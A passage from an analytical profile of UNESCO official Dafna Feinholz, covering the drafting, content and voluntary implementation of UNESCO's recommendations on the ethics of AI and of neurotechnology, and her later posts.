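In a mid-2020 draft, UNESCO (2020) placed the rules for AI "at the intersection of" ethics, human rights and law. The adopted text bases them on law and human rights, with ethics later in the list. Its preamble also adds gender equality, economic justice and environmental protection to the stated aims. Government negotiators had an obvious reason to prefer the firmer legal basis, but the experts could have made these changes themselves in a later draft.

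### What states adopted

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. Ten principles make these values more specific: proportionality and avoiding harm, safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public awareness, and governance that involves many groups and adapts to change. The Recommendation also sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas, including data, gender, culture, jobs and health. It avoids a fixed definition of AI, because one would soon be out of date, and covers systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour".

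The Recommendation comes with two tools. A readiness assessment helps governments find out how prepared they are to apply it. An ethical impact assessment examines a particular AI system's benefits and risks, and the measures that could prevent or reduce harm. For example, a health ministry that wanted software to predict heart attacks would have to ask whose medical records the developer had used. Feinholz's essay includes a similar case. Heart attacks produce different symptoms in women and men, so a system trained on men's records would give biased predictions for women.

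Much of this would be familiar to a member of a research ethics committee. UNESCO's text includes informed consent to the use of personal data, an assessment of risks in advance and a fair share of the benefits for poorer countries. Its preamble calls for respecting the wish of some people not to take part in every technological development, much as a patient may decline to join a trial. Feinholz said in 2021 that the impact assessment helps people identify and manage risks. She did not mention any power to stop a project, whereas a research ethics committee can refuse a study.

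### Feinholz, Ramos and the staff who apply the text

Feinholz told a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2025 that she "was also leading the process of the elaboration" of the Recommendation, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2025). The claim is credible if "process" means the Secretariat's work. The document codes support this reading, as do UNESCO's terms of reference for a junior post in AI ethics, written before the adoption, which put the post under her direct supervision. MWC Barcelona's speaker biography *Irakli Khodeli* places Khodeli in the bioethics team and says that he returned to Paris in 2020 to support the drafting. None of this shows that Feinholz wrote a particular passage. The experts drafted the text, and the member states decided what stayed in it.

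Gabriela Ramos, who is also Mexican, became Feinholz's superior in 2020, when she took over the social and human sciences sector. Institut Montaigne's *Gabriela Ramos* includes the ethics of AI in her agenda there. Ramos arrived after the COMEST study and the mandate, so she did not start the project from inside UNESCO, but she led the sector through the drafting, negotiations and adoption. Feinholz was section chief throughout the project. It is reasonable to credit Ramos with the political leadership and Feinholz with directing the staff work, though no published account divides the task exactly this way.

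Responsibility for applying the Recommendation has been shared more widely. Khodeli became head of UNESCO's Ethics of AI Unit and leads the team that helps countries put the text into effect, so he is probably the official who runs implementation day to day. Mariagrazia Squicciarini, an economist who headed the sector's executive office, often represented the Recommendation in public. She presented it to a standards body six months after its adoption (Squicciarini 2022, *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*). By 2025 she was leading research and policy work on the ethics of AI and neurotechnology, according to Green Transition Forum's *Dr. Mariagrazia Squicciarini*. Digital Watch's *Ethical AI* lists her as the moderator of a UNESCO panel on the subject in February 2026. UNESCO's response to a UN questionnaire on technology for development named another official, Lihui Xu, as its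 contact for the Recommendation.

Feinholz remained involved, and her later post as acting director probably put her in charge of much of this work. Under a UNESCO vacancy notice for that post, *Director for Research, Ethics and Inclusion (Social and Human Sciences)*, the director oversees the Recommendation's implementation. Even so, colleagues have done most of the programme's work since 2021.

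### Her case for ethics

On 22 September 2021, two months before the adoption, Feinholz presented the draft to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. In her slides, *Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), she argued, as she has since, that AI technologies are not neutral, because people build values into them when they choose what to develop and which data to use. Ethics, in her account, makes those values explicit so that others can question them. She also argued that ethics offers a response where regulation "does not or cannot exist".

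For example, if a school wants to buy software that measures how well pupils concentrate, and no national law covers it, the head teacher can still ask whether the product works, who will keep the data and whether pupils may refuse. These questions help a head teacher who wants to do the right thing, but they are much less useful if the supplier doesn't want to answer.

In the 2024 essay, Feinholz also warns against treating AI as a person. She describes AI systems as algorithms and very sophisticated programs, not intelligent beings, and writes that the Recommendation rules out giving them legal personality. She argues that if a court relies on a program and hands down an unjust sentence, the victim needs somebody who can answer for it and repair the damage. UNESCO's text supports her by stating that states should always be able to trace responsibility to physical persons or "existing legal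 entities". Her argument does not depend on how capable the program is, since a company can be liable for an advanced system as easily as for a simple one.

Most of the risks she names concern data and its use against people. She begins with privacy, asking what happened to the data from systems that gave early warnings of covid-19, and whether somebody might later use such tools to monitor students and employees. Her other concerns are disinformation, echo chambers, the radicalisation of some groups, election manipulation, surveillance, a widening gap between people with and without access to technology, and biased decisions on loans, hiring, promotion and criminal guilt. The essay also cites GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to show how much data AI needs, but parameters are the values a model adjusts during training, not the data it learns from.

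The essay does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people might be unable to correct or switch off an AI system that acts against their wishes. Feinholz writes that if people conclude they should stop using a system, they will have to consider how to do so, which assumes they still can. She came somewhat closer to the subject in a November 2025 interview, saying that the more people surrender to the power of these tools, "the more we are going to be taken over" (Lennon, 2025, *Mind over machine*). But the danger she describes there is people giving up their own judgement, and her remedy is for them to decide what the tools should do.

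In places the essay makes the Recommendation sound stronger than it is. Feinholz writes that it calls for a ban on using AI for the surveillance of populations. Its proportionality principle says only that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". This wording clearly opposes mass surveillance, but states apply the Recommendation voluntarily, and a government could accept the principle without passing a law. Feinholz also writes that AI should undergo ethical supervision once people have decided that they need it and that no other solution exists. The same principle asks for a method that is appropriate, proportionate and scientifically sound, which is an easier test to pass.

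She also writes that the Recommendation considers the risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and soon proved to have anticipated it. This claim is harder to judge. The chapters on scope, values and principles never use the term "generative AI", and they give prediction and decision-making as typical results of AI. They do mention automated journalism and disinformation, and the broad description of AI easily covers a chatbot. A government could therefore apply the principles to ChatGPT when it appeared a year later. This supports the drafters' decision not to define AI too narrowly, but it doesn't show that they foresaw the technology.

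### Does a voluntary text work?

At the Geneva meeting, Feinholz defended non-binding standards. She said they last because they address the ethical issues behind a technology, which change more slowly than the technology does, and that each country can adapt them to its needs. In 2001 she had been more sceptical about what declarations achieve if they aren't put into practice, and in Geneva she still wanted standards to come with tools for implementing them.

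The best evidence at the meeting came from Thailand, whose Electronic Transactions Development Agency was trying to apply the Recommendation. Its director, Chaichana Mitrpant, said Thailand had drafted an AI bill two years earlier. Victims of fraud and faulty products supported it, but developers objected to the cost, and the government decided to wait. The agency then set up a centre to monitor AI risks and published guidelines that drew on UNESCO's values and principles. The central bank was using those guidelines to write its own for banks, and one for government agencies was still going through the cabinet. Mitrpant praised the Recommendation but said his agency still had difficulty applying it to Thai conditions. The Recommendation had clearly influenced officials, but nearly four years after its adoption Thailand still had no AI law.

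Mira Wolf-Bauwens, a philosopher who had worked on quantum computing at IBM, said she had spent a year interviewing colleagues about their motives. She found that they wanted to help solve problems such as carbon capture and did not want to exaggerate what their machines could do. She then heard some of the same people tell clients at conferences that the machines could already solve the clients' problems. In her experience, "ethics" in the technology industry usually means compliance with existing law.

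If she is right, many companies already know what they ought to do, and another statement of principles will not change what they are paid to do. Asked a related question, Feinholz said the law never resolves every dilemma, so people will always need ethics for the rest. This is true but does not address the commercial pressure. Wolf-Bauwens admitted she had no solution either.

### The neurotechnology Recommendation

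Neurotechnology measures or alters the activity of the nervous system. Lennon describes a man in Portugal who answered questions from the audience at a UN conference in 2024. Locked-in syndrome had left him unable to move any part of his body, and a brain-computer interface turned his thoughts into words in his own voice. Neurotechnology was closer to Feinholz's old field than AI was, and the International Bioethics Committee had already worked on it.

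UNESCO followed almost the same procedure and timetable for its neurotechnology recommendation as it had for AI. According to UNESCO's first draft, the General Conference asked in November 2023 for a recommendation within two years. Feinholz's 2025 slides, *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, describe the later steps. A group of 24 experts from all regions first met in April 2024, with a background document from the Secretariat. In June and July UNESCO held 25 national, subregional and regional consultations covering 110 countries, and a global one online. The slides give a figure of 7,000 for the online consultation but do not make clear whether it counts people or comments. The experts finished their draft in August, and states could comment in writing from 23 September to the end of the year. From 12 to 16 May 2025, 160 experts from 80 countries negotiated the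 text, with observers present.

Fewer than half of UNESCO's 194 member states sent experts to the meeting in May, although every state could comment on the recommendation and take part in the final decision. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's claim that all 194 negotiate such recommendations "word by word" therefore calls for some caution.

States adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in November 2025. Ara's *It is necessary to put limits on neurotechnology* (2026) dates the adoption to 11 November, while Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* dates it to 12 November. According to Smedley (2025), the text came into force on 12 November.

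Feinholz acknowledges in her slides that the draft has a similar structure to the AI Recommendation. Like the Recommendation, it sets out values (seven), then principles (nine), then policy areas, and it covers the technology from conception to disposal. Some of the wording is nearly identical, such as the description of ethics as a "systematic normative reflection" on a framework of values, principles and actions. The new material concerns the mind and includes freedom of thought, the protection of children, the use of devices at school and work, and enhancement, which means using the technology to improve a healthy person's abilities.

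The most important choice in the draft was to treat as sensitive both brain recordings and any other data from which somebody can infer a mental state. It would cover heart rate and sleep data from a watch, for instance, if the manufacturer could infer from that data that the wearer was anxious. A rule limited to brain recordings would have been easy to avoid, because a company could have inferred the same thing from a different sensor.

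Feinholz told Lennon that the issue was "freedom of thought, agency and mental privacy". She said AI already profiles people, and neurotechnology could also measure brain activity directly and even change the nervous system in ways that allow manipulation. She thought people who say they have nothing to hide do not understand what they are giving away, and that users should know a device is safe and be able to stop using it.

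The experts included people with a commercial interest in the subject. Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who helped to draft the text, founded a company that uses AI to decode what people want to say from their brain activity. He brought knowledge that the group needed, and in Geneva he spoke frankly about pressure from investors to make money and about firms that sell neurotechnology without scientific validation. But his company makes the kind of device that the standard covers, so his role in writing it deserves the same scrutiny as a drug company's role in research ethics.

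The Recommendation is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy points out. Feinholz told Lennon that a restaurant customer does not need to know how to cook, but can complain to the owner if the spaghetti carbonara makes them sick, and that neurotechnology needs a similar chain of accountability, with redress and compensation. The customer's complaint matters because food-safety inspectors and courts can act on it. Someone whose headband has passed on data about their mood has no such protection until a government creates it, and the Recommendation can only encourage governments to do so.

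### Acting director

By July 2025 Feinholz was acting director of the Division of Research, Ethics and Inclusion. A biography published by the UN Global Disability Fund also lists her as section chief at that time, so she held both posts. The director's role was much broader. According to an earlier UNESCO vacancy notice, the director oversees sections for bioethics, youth, and inclusion and rights, along with programmes to combat racism and protect scientists. Lennon still called her the division's acting head in November 2025.

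The leadership above her then changed. MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2025), an organisation chart from Japan's education ministry, shows Ramos heading the social and human sciences sector in February 2025. The April 2026 chart, MEXT's *ユネスコ事務局（本部）の組織* (2026), shows the post as vacant, with the name of Lidia Brito, another assistant director-general, in brackets. In May 2026, UNESCO was recruiting one person to lead both the natural and the social sciences, according to its *Assistant Director-General for Sciences*.

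Feinholz's position in late 2026 is uncertain. The bioethics section appears to still exist, because the United Nations events page under its code, *UNESCO/SHS/REI/BIO*, lists a session of the International Bioethics Committee from 28 September to 2 October 2026. The listing does not name the section's chief, and UNESCO had advertised the division's directorship, so someone else may since have taken it over.
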